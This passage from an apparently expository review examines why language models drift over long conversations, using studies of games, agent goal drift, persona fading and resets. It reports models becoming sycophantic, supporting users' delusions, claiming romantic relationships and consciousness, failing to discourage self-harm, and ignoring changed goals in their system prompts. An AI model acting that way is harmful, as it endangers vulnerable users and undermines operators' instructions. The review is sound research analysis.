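| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

The last two columns give strong evidence that the content of the history affects behaviour. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 6.9% of its choices after 80 real rounds and 97.4% after an equally long, mostly invented record. Although the paper doesn't stress it, all five models also cooperated more with the long, cooperative record than with 2 real rounds alone (first column), so a long history can push behaviour in either direction.

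Liu and colleagues conclude that content causes the decline and context length does not. The claim about content is well supported, but the experiment holds length fixed, so it can't show that length has no effect. Testing whether length also lowers cooperation would require another condition, with 2 real rounds and enough irrelevant text to fill the space of the other 78.

The measured effect also includes feedback between the two players, who continued the game live. A player who read a friendly record and cooperated gave its partner a real cooperative round to read next. This feedback no longer kept cooperation high when the record contained more real rounds. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell from 87.9% with 2 real rounds to 70.8% with 10 and 11.6% with 40, even though half the record was still perfectly cooperative. The real rounds were always the most recent ones, so the models may have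 been giving extra weight to recent evidence.

In another game, the researchers tested whether invented records raise cooperation regardless of their content by having some of the invented rounds show both players making the least cooperative choice. With 2 real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the purely cooperative record but only 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%, but Gemma 3 cooperated over 94% of the time after both records.

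Reasoning had the opposite effect in the trust game from its effect on running sums. With 80 real rounds visible, Llama 3.3 always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. This may be because a partner's betrayals are relevant to whether to trust that partner, while earlier wrong totals don't help with adding the next number. Reasoning could therefore reduce copying from the history and still strengthen inference from it.

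Alternatively, models that answered without reasoning may have barely responded to the game, as some pretrained models did in *COOPSHIFT*. In a public goods game, Gemma 3 without reasoning earned the payoff for no cooperation at nearly every history length.

### Taking over from another agent

An experimenter can also give a model a history that another model produced, which avoids inventing text. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini in the stock-market simulation of Arike and colleagues. Several models that had kept to their goal for 30 steps of their own drifted after 30 steps by GPT-4o-mini. The contents of the history probably caused the drift, although its length in tokens may also have differed.

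The models inherited GPT-4o-mini's investments as well as its text, and the drift score depends on what the fund holds. In a variant where the assigned goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only after the researchers stated explicitly in the system prompt that it had to use its whole budget, including shares it already held. Some of the apparent drift therefore came from uncertainty about the task. All the takeovers in the main test also continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have had a stronger or weaker influence.

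Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched in most cases.

Distance from the system prompt is an unlikely explanation for the failures. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed the original profit instruction for 30 steps despite pressure to abandon it. After only 15 steps, they ignored a system prompt instruction that conflicted with their history. But the two cases differ in more than the history, because the pressure in the second was towards profit, which models may give in to more easily.

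In the test with a change of goal, most models drifted more in the 32-step version than in the 16-step version, and the researchers suggest that length may play a part. But the longer record also contained about twice as many examples of pursuing the old goal, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples. Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where models had to rank patients by insurance status. When models were given GPT-4o-mini's history of resisting or yielding to ordinary pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably.

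### Changing a single number

The smallest edit in these studies altered one number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time, without writing out its reasoning. For each record, the model wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. It also had to report any code it had already seen. Over 20 runs of 400 steps, it never got the count wrong.

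At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest reply and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

The edit left the length of the history almost unchanged, so the model must have been using the number in its previous reply. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the task asked for a running count and adding 1 to the last number is a sensible way to keep one. Serval notes that the model could have been following such a rule, treating its last answer as authoritative, or just continuing a pattern.

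Other results from the same task are harder to attribute to learning. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding hardly changed. The block disappeared from the history after each step, and at step 100 it made the prompt only about 14% longer. So little extra text seems unlikely to cause this much damage through slow dilution. The block may have disrupted the layout that the model relied on to find and continue its count, which would be a form of interference.

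In a repeat over 200 steps, the irrelevant block caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Stating the correct count before each message prevented all the errors, but when neutral text of the same length was added instead, 19 of 20 runs had errors. Extra text alone did not help, though the statement differed from the neutral text in wording as well as information.

Serval also found a decline that self-conditioning doesn't easily explain. The chance of the model making its first mistake in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step to 0.011 after step 200. The increase remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history, but that analysis rests on five late errors on each of two computers. The late steps were also harder, because they included repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones.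 When codes were repeated after 5 or 40 records, the model missed no more repeats late in the run than early on.

### Implausible histories and missing reactions

Every edit creates a conversation that didn't happen, and some of these conversations are odd. In one, a user asks for a program over six messages, and the assistant answers "Acknowledged" each time. In another, a player cooperates for 78 rounds and then defects for two. If the model behaves differently, it may be reacting to the oddity instead of the content the experimenter meant to change. Histories from another model avoid invented text, but their style may still be unfamiliar, and the new model has to defend or abandon decisions it would not have made.

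Edits can also remove text that later messages refer to. In one real chat that Huang and colleagues examined, the user says that "the second one" isn't working, meaning the second reference in an earlier reply. Without that reply, nobody could tell what the user meant. Some of the harm from removing replies comes from losing information like this, and that harm is weak evidence about whether the replies were causing drift.

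Replaying the user's messages exactly also limits what the experiment can measure. Li and colleagues point out that a real user might have written something else after a different reply, and their estimates exclude this effect. At the furniture shop, the assistant's jokes encourage the customer to joke back. Suppose that replacing the assistant's replies with formal ones, while keeping the customer's 39 casual messages, lowers the share of probes that draw an opinion from 61% to 40%. If the assistant had been formal all afternoon, the customer might have become more businesslike, and the share might have been 20%. The experiment would then measure the replies' direct effect of 21 points but miss the further 20 points due to the change in the customer's messages.

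Measuring the whole effect requires letting the conversation continue after the edit, as Liu and colleagues did with their games. A simulated customer could likewise respond to the formal replies, but the two conversations would soon also differ in length and in the customer's messages.

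## Evidence from unedited conversations

Unedited chats avoid the oddities of rewritten ones. The assistant's replies answer what the user wrote, the user reacts to them, and the exchange can last for hundreds of messages. But content and length increase together, as they did in the furniture shop's record.

### Replaying the chats of people who came to harm

*DelusionEval* uses chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, linked to chatbot use. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and replayed them to newer models. At each user message, the model being tested receives the original text up to that point and writes a reply. The researchers score the reply and then discard it, as with a probe, but the question is different each time.

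The researchers used GPT-5.1 to classify the replies for 16 behaviours in five categories: sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), support for delusions, claims of a personal relationship, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. To test the effect of context, they added up to 400 earlier messages from the same chat before each excerpt and gave the combined text to GPT-5.4. In the excerpts about suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and 41.1% with 350 of them. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, showed the kind of weakening that OpenAI had described in August 2025.

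The extra messages came before the excerpt, so they did not move the user's latest messages further from the reply. The replay also left out any system prompt from the original chat, so there was no opening instruction whose influence could weaken. If degradation caused the change, it must have done so through dilution or interference rather than distance.

The two percentages come from different sets of excerpts, however. Many excerpts had fewer than 350 messages before them, and the researchers dropped those from the 350-message result but kept them in the baseline. The 41.1% therefore describes only long chats. If the people in those chats were more unwell, or hinted at suicide less directly, the rate might have been higher even without the extra text. The researchers also plotted results for a constant set of excerpts, but only for support for delusions and for discouraging violence.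 The self-harm result is based on 40 excerpts from six people.

### Does depth matter beyond content?

To separate the depth of the context from what the assistant had already done, the researchers fitted this regression to each category:

y = α + β_d × (N / 100) + β_p × (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of extra messages, and p is the share of the assistant's earlier replies in the context that showed the same behaviour. The coefficient β_d estimates how much 100 extra messages change the probability when p stays the same. For GPT-5.4, the estimates were:

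| Category | Change per 100 extra messages |
|---|---|
| Claims of a relationship | About +6 points |
| Support for delusions | About +4 points |
| Discouraging harm | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating harm | Not distinguishable from zero |

The researchers conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated assistant content. The regression doesn't support this, because p measures the share of replies that show the behavior, while the amount of evidence depends on how many do. Suppose half of the assistant's replies express romantic interest. A context with 10 assistant replies then contains 5 examples to continue, and one with 60 contains 30. Since p is 0.5 in both cases, the regression attributes any effect of the 25 additional examples to depth. In the Bayesian calculation for the furniture shop, 25 more contrary turns would multiply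 the odds by about 95.

The regression leaves out the user's messages. A hundred extra messages include dozens from a user who may be describing a secret mission or declaring love for the chatbot, and under the in-context learning explanation, all of them are evidence that shapes the assistant's replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the earlier study of the same transcripts, defines a label for user messages that show delusional thinking, which could fill this gap. The regression also leaves out the assistant's other behaviour, so if the assistant claimed to be conscious 40 times, those claims wouldn't count towards the prediction of romantic interest.

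Errors in the labels add to the problem. The judging method agreed with human raters about 78% of the time, so p is a noisy measure, while the number of extra messages is exact. Adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of its effect, and some of the remainder then appears as an effect of depth.

A longer real history seems to change GPT-5.4's replies, but depth may only be a proxy for how much evidence the conversation gives the model to learn from. The lack of any effect on sycophancy counts slightly against a general loss of safety training, which should have increased flattery too. A factorial design that varied length and evidence separately would be more conclusive, with 350 messages from someone else's uneventful chat as the length-matched control.

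### One history, opposite effects

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that the same long history made some models safer, whereas it should make every model less safe if length by itself weakened safety training. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, in a chat of 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens) with GPT-5 Instant. Five other models then received none of this chat, the first 50 turns or all of it, unedited, followed by a test message, such as one in which Lee plans to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky and for protective behaviour.

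| Model and measure | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

GPT-5.2 Instant also became safer over 50 turns. Its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71, and its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast already had a high risk score of 1.65 with no history, and its increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

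The averages for 116 turns appear to include three test messages that the researchers used only with the full history, so the first two columns are the fairer comparison. The significance tests used only the 12 messages common to all three conditions.

Degradation can't explain the improvement in Claude and GPT-5.2, because losing track of a conversation doesn't make a model better at recognising a crisis. GPT-5.2 used the history to infer something about the user when it quoted Lee's earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called it a red flag. GPT-4o instead continued the assistant's side of the history, taking over the original chatbot's adopted name, "Anima", and its claim to be conscious. Both models were learning from context, in two of the senses distinguished earlier. However, nobody had predicted which model would do which, so these results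 are consistent with the learning explanation but don't test it.

Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that length and content changed together, but they doubt that an equally long, unremarkable chat would have done the same harm. They didn't test one. A small experiment with Grok suggests they are right about that model. With no conversation history, Grok replied to Lee that it had no emotions and didn't return his love. When the researchers added a few details to the message, including the name Anima and a mention of shared discoveries, Grok said it loved him.

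These results come from a single role-played history. Nearly every combination of model, amount of history and message had only one reply, and the raters knew how much history each model had seen. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the small number of models and the loosely controlled script, in which Lee's messages depended on the chatbot's replies. The loose script matters less here because all five models read the same finished text.

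### Real histories and synthetic ones of the same length

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes a length-matched control for sycophancy. In the study, 38 US college students used GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, each in one continuous chat. The chats averaged 90 user messages and 34,416 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

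Each request came with no history, a student's real history, a synthetic history of the same length, or a memory profile (a summary of what the chat revealed about the student). The synthetic histories consisted of short, unrelated conversations from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written chats about facts and writing tasks. The last three columns show the change from the no-history rate in percentage points.

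| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Synthetic history | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 | +2.1 | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 |

The synthetic histories significantly changed sycophancy in four of the five models, raising it in three and lowering it in one. That shouldn't happen if only relevant content matters, so this is some of the better evidence that earlier text can alter a model's manner even when it contains no information about the user. It isn't clean evidence that length caused the change. In chats about facts and writing tasks, the assistant rarely has reason to tell people they behaved badly, so the models could have been copying an obliging assistant. There was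 also no short synthetic history to test whether the amount of text made a difference.

Jain and colleagues compared the real histories with no history and found no significant change in GPT-5.1. The synthetic histories are a better baseline for measuring the effect of content. Compared with them, the real histories made GPT-5.1 almost 14 points more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 points more. The real-history figures apply only to the eight students who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression has separate terms for gender and politics. Averaged over all 38 students, the differences between real and synthetic histories were about 11 points for GPT-5.1 and less than 1 for Gemini. What the students had written seems to have affected GPT-5.1 a good deal, while any long history affected Gemini about equally.

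The memory profiles had by far the largest effects on three models, even though they were distilled from the real histories, so more text clearly wasn't needed for a larger effect. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have mattered more than the facts about the student.

Llama 4 Scout's figures exclude 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones because the model produced gibberish after them, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". This is clearly degradation, but it doesn't mean the model became more agreeable. Content may have contributed even to these breakdowns, since the synthetic histories caused more of them than real histories of the same length.

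The students also rated how closely political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on its own. But the match improved by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale, for each step up in how accurately the model had inferred the student's politics. The learning explanation predicts this, but a longer chat may also reveal more about a student's politics, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

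*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a much larger set of tests, 80,433 trials in which Prasad (2026) found that the filler's length reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the filler leaned towards agreeing with the user or correcting them had a substantially larger effect than its length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a design that keeps the history at about 32,000 tokens and varies the proportions of personal and technical conversation, which would also show how the effect grows with the amount of evidence.

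### When models talk only to each other

Conversations between chatbots often end the same way, even with no human user to steer them. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, as summarised by Ko and Geiping. In about 90% or more of conversations between two copies of the model, the talk moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points). *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the gratitude and symbol phases within the first half of their dialogues and stayed there.

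Ko and Geiping's debates, described earlier, had topics but no user and no task. To measure how far apart the models' characteristic endpoints were, Ko and Geiping converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic. Selected conversations ended in similar places when repeated.

One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies:

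S = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A

W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' replies, and D is the distance between their centres. (The paper writes the numerator as an equivalent average over pairs of replies.) All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as a sign of separation. But S is always above 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. The repeated runs and the style scores are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next-highest model scored 0.116.

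Degradation can explain why a debater forgets its side and returns to its default manner. It can't easily explain spiritual bliss, because Claude doesn't answer in symbols when it has no instructions and no history. It also doesn't explain the pull between partners noted earlier. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%.

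Distribution shift is a better candidate for why the models leave their normal behaviour, since the training data probably contains few conversations between two assistants with nobody to stop them. However, it doesn't explain why the models end up thanking each other.

Self-conditioning explains more of the pattern. If a model tends slightly towards warmth, its copy answers each warm reply a little more warmly, and the tendency grows with each exchange. Models differ in their tendencies, so they reach different end states. Steady movement in one direction would normally fail the martingale test, but conversations have a natural course and many human ones end in thanks, so a good predictor of text should produce some steady movement. Starting a new conversation with only the last few messages of a blissful one would test whether length is necessary. If the models continue in the same style,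 the content is enough to sustain it.

### Whose conversations, and whose replies?

Replays of real chats show how models respond to text that no experimenter would think to write, at lengths that invented dialogues seldom reach, but the choice of chats limits what can be concluded. *DelusionEval* uses excerpts from the chats of people who had been harmed, and selects passages where the original assistant had behaved badly. When GPT-4o was given these passages, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had also written. Some of the original replies were probably bad by chance, so a second attempt will usually look better. The replays also left out the earlier chat and any memory from other chats, and the comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to that.

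The selection of excerpts also affects the estimates of depth's effect. The researchers preferred excerpts that made sense without the earlier conversation, which may have reduced the effect of the extra messages. But those messages came from people in the middle of a delusion and were probably full of relevant evidence, whereas four hundred messages about meal plans might have had no effect.

A replay, like an edited history, keeps the user's messages fixed. In a live conversation, a user whose chatbot endorses a strange idea may then propose a stranger one. A replay can therefore show how GPT-5.4 responds to a person who has spent weeks talking to GPT-4o, but not whether that person would have reached the same point with GPT-5.4.

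The assistant's half of the transcript usually comes from another model, too. Claude Opus 4.5 apologised to Lee for encouraging his beliefs, though GPT-5 had written the encouragement. If Claude had conducted the conversation from the start, it might not have encouraged them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, only GPT-4.1 Mini continued from its own earlier replies, and its real histories made it no more sycophantic than the synthetic ones did.

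## Reminders, summaries and resets as tests of cause

Operators who notice drift usually try to fix it before they know why it happens. They repeat the instruction, replace old messages with a summary, or start a new conversation. Even when a remedy works, it is hard to infer the cause from it, because most remedies change several things at once.

Suppose the furniture shop's operator repeats the instruction to be formal after 60 contrary turns, and the share of probes that draw an opinion drops from 88% to 7%. This drop fits both explanations. Under degradation, the reminder helps because it puts the instruction right next to the question. Under in-context learning, the reminder is new evidence. If it favours a formal assistant by 1,000 to 1, as the original instruction did, the learning formula turns odds of 56 to 1 for "chatty" into 18 to 1 for "formal", which also gives 7%.

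### Contrasts that separate the explanations

Comparing two versions of a remedy is more informative. The table gives the result each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Contrast | Learning | Degradation | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder or an equally long placebo | Reminder works better; a formal placebo helps a little | Only the reminder works | Neither helps much, because the chat is still long |
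| Same reminder after contrary or irrelevant turns | Behaviour worse after contrary turns | Same behaviour after both | Same behaviour after both |
| Removing contrary turns or as many irrelevant ones | Only removing contrary turns helps | Both help equally | Both help if the chat is then short enough to be familiar |
| Summary that keeps the evidence but cuts the length | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

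The placebo shows whether the reminder's content matters or any interruption would have the same effect, but it does little to distinguish learning from degradation. Removing turns distinguishes them better. After 40 contrary and 40 irrelevant turns, the learning formula gives a 60% probability of "chatty". Removing 20 contrary turns lowers that to 4%, while removing 20 irrelevant ones leaves it at 60%. Under uniform attention, either removal raises the instruction's share of attention from 1.0% to 1.3%.

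A summary such as "The customer enjoys jokes" keeps the evidence about the customer but drops the assistant's own jokes, so an improvement after summarizing could also mean that the model had been copying those jokes.

### Five kinds of reminder

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* varied the timing and content of reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with strong or moderate ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The 1,200 conversations each ran for 28 messages. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's latest behaviour on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. A falling score meant the persona was fading.

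Some conversations had reminders at three fixed points. Others had one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value, up to five times. Each reminder was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. In a fifth remedy, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific correction, such as telling the student to show more hyperactivity.

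| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

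The reductions cover the period after the eighth message, when reminders could first take effect. Timing made no significant difference overall. The full persona worked better than the two sentences, but the difference was not significant for the strong or moderate persona alone.

The two-sentence reminder contains no details of the persona, so it can work only if the model can still use the description in its system prompt. The model evidently still had access to the persona when it stopped acting on it. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) cites a similar result from the DriftBench benchmark, where models accurately restated constraints they were breaking.

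Otherwise, the results fit both main explanations. Repeating the full persona restores more of the instruction and also gives the model more evidence. The goal reminders in *Drift No More?* are ambiguous in the same way. The persona study also had no placebo of equal length, which matters because *ContextEcho* found that even short exchanges on unrelated subjects partly restored a model's usual manner. The specific correction is no better a test of cause, because it gave the model new information about the items it was scored on.

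Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, but the reply itself remained in the history. If the drift came mainly from self-conditioning, these more in-character replies should have kept later ones in character too. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the full persona five times instead of three. The score was 4.6 points higher at the sixth rating, which now came just after a reminder, but the final scores were almost the same, at 13.55 and 13.22. The two extra reminders therefore had almost no lasting effect, which counts slightly against self-conditioning, although they directly affected only two of the student's 14 replies.

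### Repeating the instruction in every message

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, because they varied the reminders and the content of the history separately. They used 28 instructions that a program can check, such as starting each reply with "Indeed" or never using the word "hate". Each conversation had 10, 25 or 50 rounds of general-knowledge questions. In each conversation, the assistant's earlier replies all broke the instruction, all obeyed it, or were ordinary answers written without regard to it. The instruction appeared in every user message, only the first, or none.

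The table shows how often Llama 3 70B obeyed the instruction in its final reply.

| Instruction appears in | Rounds | Earlier replies break it | Ordinary replies | Earlier replies obey it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 8.6% | 35.4% | 59.3% |
| First message | 10 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 83.2% |
| First message | 50 | 16.1% | 49.3% | 77.5% |
| Every user message | 10 | 75.7% | 74.6% | 91.8% |
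| Every user message | 50 | 31.4% | 60.7% | 85.4% |

In the last row, the latest message contains the instruction, yet compliance ranges from 31.4% to 85.4% depending on the earlier replies. The histories were nearly the same length, so this is strong evidence that the model was learning from them. Going from 10 rounds to 50 lowered compliance by 44 points when the earlier replies broke the instruction, but by only 6 when they followed it.

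With ordinary replies, obedience fell by about 14 points even though the instruction was in every message. Most of this decline probably came from counterexamples too, rather than from degradation, because an ordinary answer that doesn't start with "Indeed" breaks the instruction. Obedience fell by 24 points for style instructions of this kind, but by only 5 for the security and alignment instructions, many of which just forbid a word or letter and are easy to obey by accident.

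The models are old, and Robinette and colleagues put the instructions in user messages rather than a system prompt. An assistant that ignores a plain instruction 49 times in a row is also an extreme case.

They then tested remedies for a single violation in an otherwise obedient conversation. In Gemma 2 27B at 50 rounds, repeating the instruction after each violation raised obedience from 31.8% to 76.4%, while rewriting the bad replies raised it only to 40.0%. This seems to favour the explanation that the instruction loses salience over the explanation that the model copies its earlier violations. But rewriting should have left an entirely obedient history, and the model scored 63.6% after such histories in the main experiment. The rewriting may have been unreliable, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

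Their most effective remedy for this model reserved a share of attention for the instruction and raised obedience to 81.2%. But in the smaller Gemma 7B, it lowered average obedience from 56.7% to 41.0%. Like the attention boost of Li and colleagues, this remedy could help regardless of what had weakened the instruction.

### Telling a model to forget

A verbal reset tells the model to disregard the history but leaves that history in the context. Shnaidman (2026) tested this in *Reset Is Not Recovery* on seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A user insisted three times, more forcefully each time, on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The average probability the models gave that answer rose from 10% to about 85%, then fell to 40% when the user asked the model to reset and rely on factual knowledge.

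Fading can't explain the remaining 30 points, because the instruction to be factual was in the latest message. A neutral history with the same number of turns produced no such increase, but its messages weren't irrelevant padding, since they reminded the model to be factual.

Each of the seven models took two tests, making 14 combinations. Shnaidman counted a combination as recovered only if the model's answers were close, by five measures, to those it gave with no history.

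| Remedy | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reset | 2 of 14 |
| User withdraws the claim | 2 of 14 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary that omits the claim | 11 of 14 |
| Deleting the history | 14 of 14 |

In five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman removed the user's three attempts one by one, starting with the most forceful. The excess probability of the wrong answer fell from 46 points to 41, then 28, then almost zero. Each attempt evidently had some influence, as the learning explanation predicts. But removing the attempts also removed the model's own answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to agree with its earlier answers. The conversations also had too few turns to show much about the effect of length.

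Another version kept the conversation history but added trusted evidence to the final message. Accuracy rose to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset. New evidence can therefore outweigh old evidence, though the new evidence in this test came from its reference answers.

### Summaries that keep the mistakes

Shnaidman's summary removed the evidence along with the text, but *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a summary designed to keep the evidence. The researchers used 107 database problems in the test that gives a model its problem in pieces. At each turn, a second model condensed the conversation, with instructions to preserve its content and not to look for mistakes.

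GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1% with the full history, and 53.3% and 47.7% in two runs with the condensed history. It scored 75.7% when the second model rebuilt the request from the user's messages and kept a record of only the earlier work it judged correct. None of 340 faithful summaries included a note that the assistant had made an error, so the assistant's wrong assumptions could carry over into the condensed history.

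This is what the learning explanation predicts, but conversations in this test are short, so there was little length to cut. The summaries may also have lost details, which could hide a benefit from shortening. The rebuilt context also had the advantage of stating the request clearly. On a set of difficult programming problems, adding the second model's analysis to the full history raised GPT-5 mini's score from 15.8% to 52.6%. Replacing the history with the same analysis gave a score of 57.9%. Most of the gain came from adding the analysis rather than removing old replies.

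The researchers also removed single passages and had the model write its final reply again. Removing a planted error raised accuracy by 37 points, while removing a passage with no content changed it by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Across 111 passages that the assistant had written itself, removal changed accuracy by an average of only 2 points, and a minority of the passages caused most of the harm.

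In the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied, a judge model had flagged 96 of GPT-5.2's replies for repeating an earlier error or sticking to an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else. To remove the content of the assistant's earlier replies but keep their length, the researchers replaced them all with equally long encyclopedia passages or unrelated code. The judge found none of these faults in the 96 new replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model can hardly repeat an error that is no longer in its context. The filler could also have caused other kinds of error that the judge was not looking for.

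### Training with unrelated turns

Training on added conversations can test the distribution-shift explanation if those conversations contain no contrary evidence. *DIAL*, the method that steers a model towards a concept at every token, comes close to this. The researchers put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests. The steered model then scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout a ten-turn conversation, compared with 0.75 at turn ten without this training. The improvement fits distribution shift well, although the model may have learned to ignore earlier turns.

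The same training did not fix a version that takes the concept from a line of text. When the line appeared only in the first message, the model lost the concept from the second turn onward and scored 0.12 by the tenth. Fading may be the reason, or the model may never have been trained to use a line from several turns back, because the unrelated turns came before the training request.

### Useful remedies and costly resets

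The evidence for learning in these studies comes mainly from comparisons that changed the content of the history, because a reminder alone could work under either main explanation. But an operator may not need to know the cause to reduce drift. Repeating the full persona at fixed times slowed its decline by about a third without any monitoring. Shnaidman's verbal reset rarely produced a full recovery, but it more than halved the probability of the wrong answer.

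Resets can do serious damage when they remove facts the model needs. In one test in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, an agent handled telephone-company support calls and used tools to diagnose faults. With the full history, three models succeeded in 68%, 70% and 79% of runs. Without the assistant's messages, which held the tool results, they failed every time, repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps. With the more careful rebuilding method, they succeeded in 58%, 58% and 72% of runs, no better than with the full history.

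Rebuilding also removed every useful passage, along with every passage the researchers had identified as harmful. The model doing the rebuilding can also pick up the original errors. When it could see the assistant's replies while working out what the user wanted, the score on the difficult programming problems fell from 53% to 11%. In separate tests, telling it to ignore those replies did not solve the problem.

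At the furniture shop, a new context built from the customer's messages would keep the measurements of the flat and the customer's jokes but lose a delivery date the assistant had looked up. The operator would do better to copy the measurements and the date into a new conversation and restate the instruction in full.

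## Evidence from inside the model

Open models let researchers look for drift in the numbers a model computes as it reads, as well as in its replies. This can help when two explanations predict the same behaviour, because different internal states can produce the same chatty answer.

### Activations and directions

For every token, each layer of a model computes a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Unlike the weights, activations depend on everything in the context so far. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space can represent a trait.

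To find such a direction for the furniture shop, an experimenter would record activations while the assistant answers formally, record them again while it is chatty, and subtract the first average from the second. Let v be the result, scaled to length 1, and h the activation from some later reply. The projection of h onto v is:

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

A higher value means the reply is closer to the chatty end. For a belief, the experimenter gives the model true and false answers, then fits a classifier to find the direction that best separates their activations.

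### What each explanation predicts

If the assistant learns from the conversation, its projection should move towards "chatty" during banter, stay the same during talk of delivery times and move back during a formal exchange. If its instruction is fading, the projection should move whatever the text is about, but no further than where it would be with no instruction. If the cause is distribution shift, activations should become unusual once the chat is longer than those in training, but the direction can't be predicted in advance.

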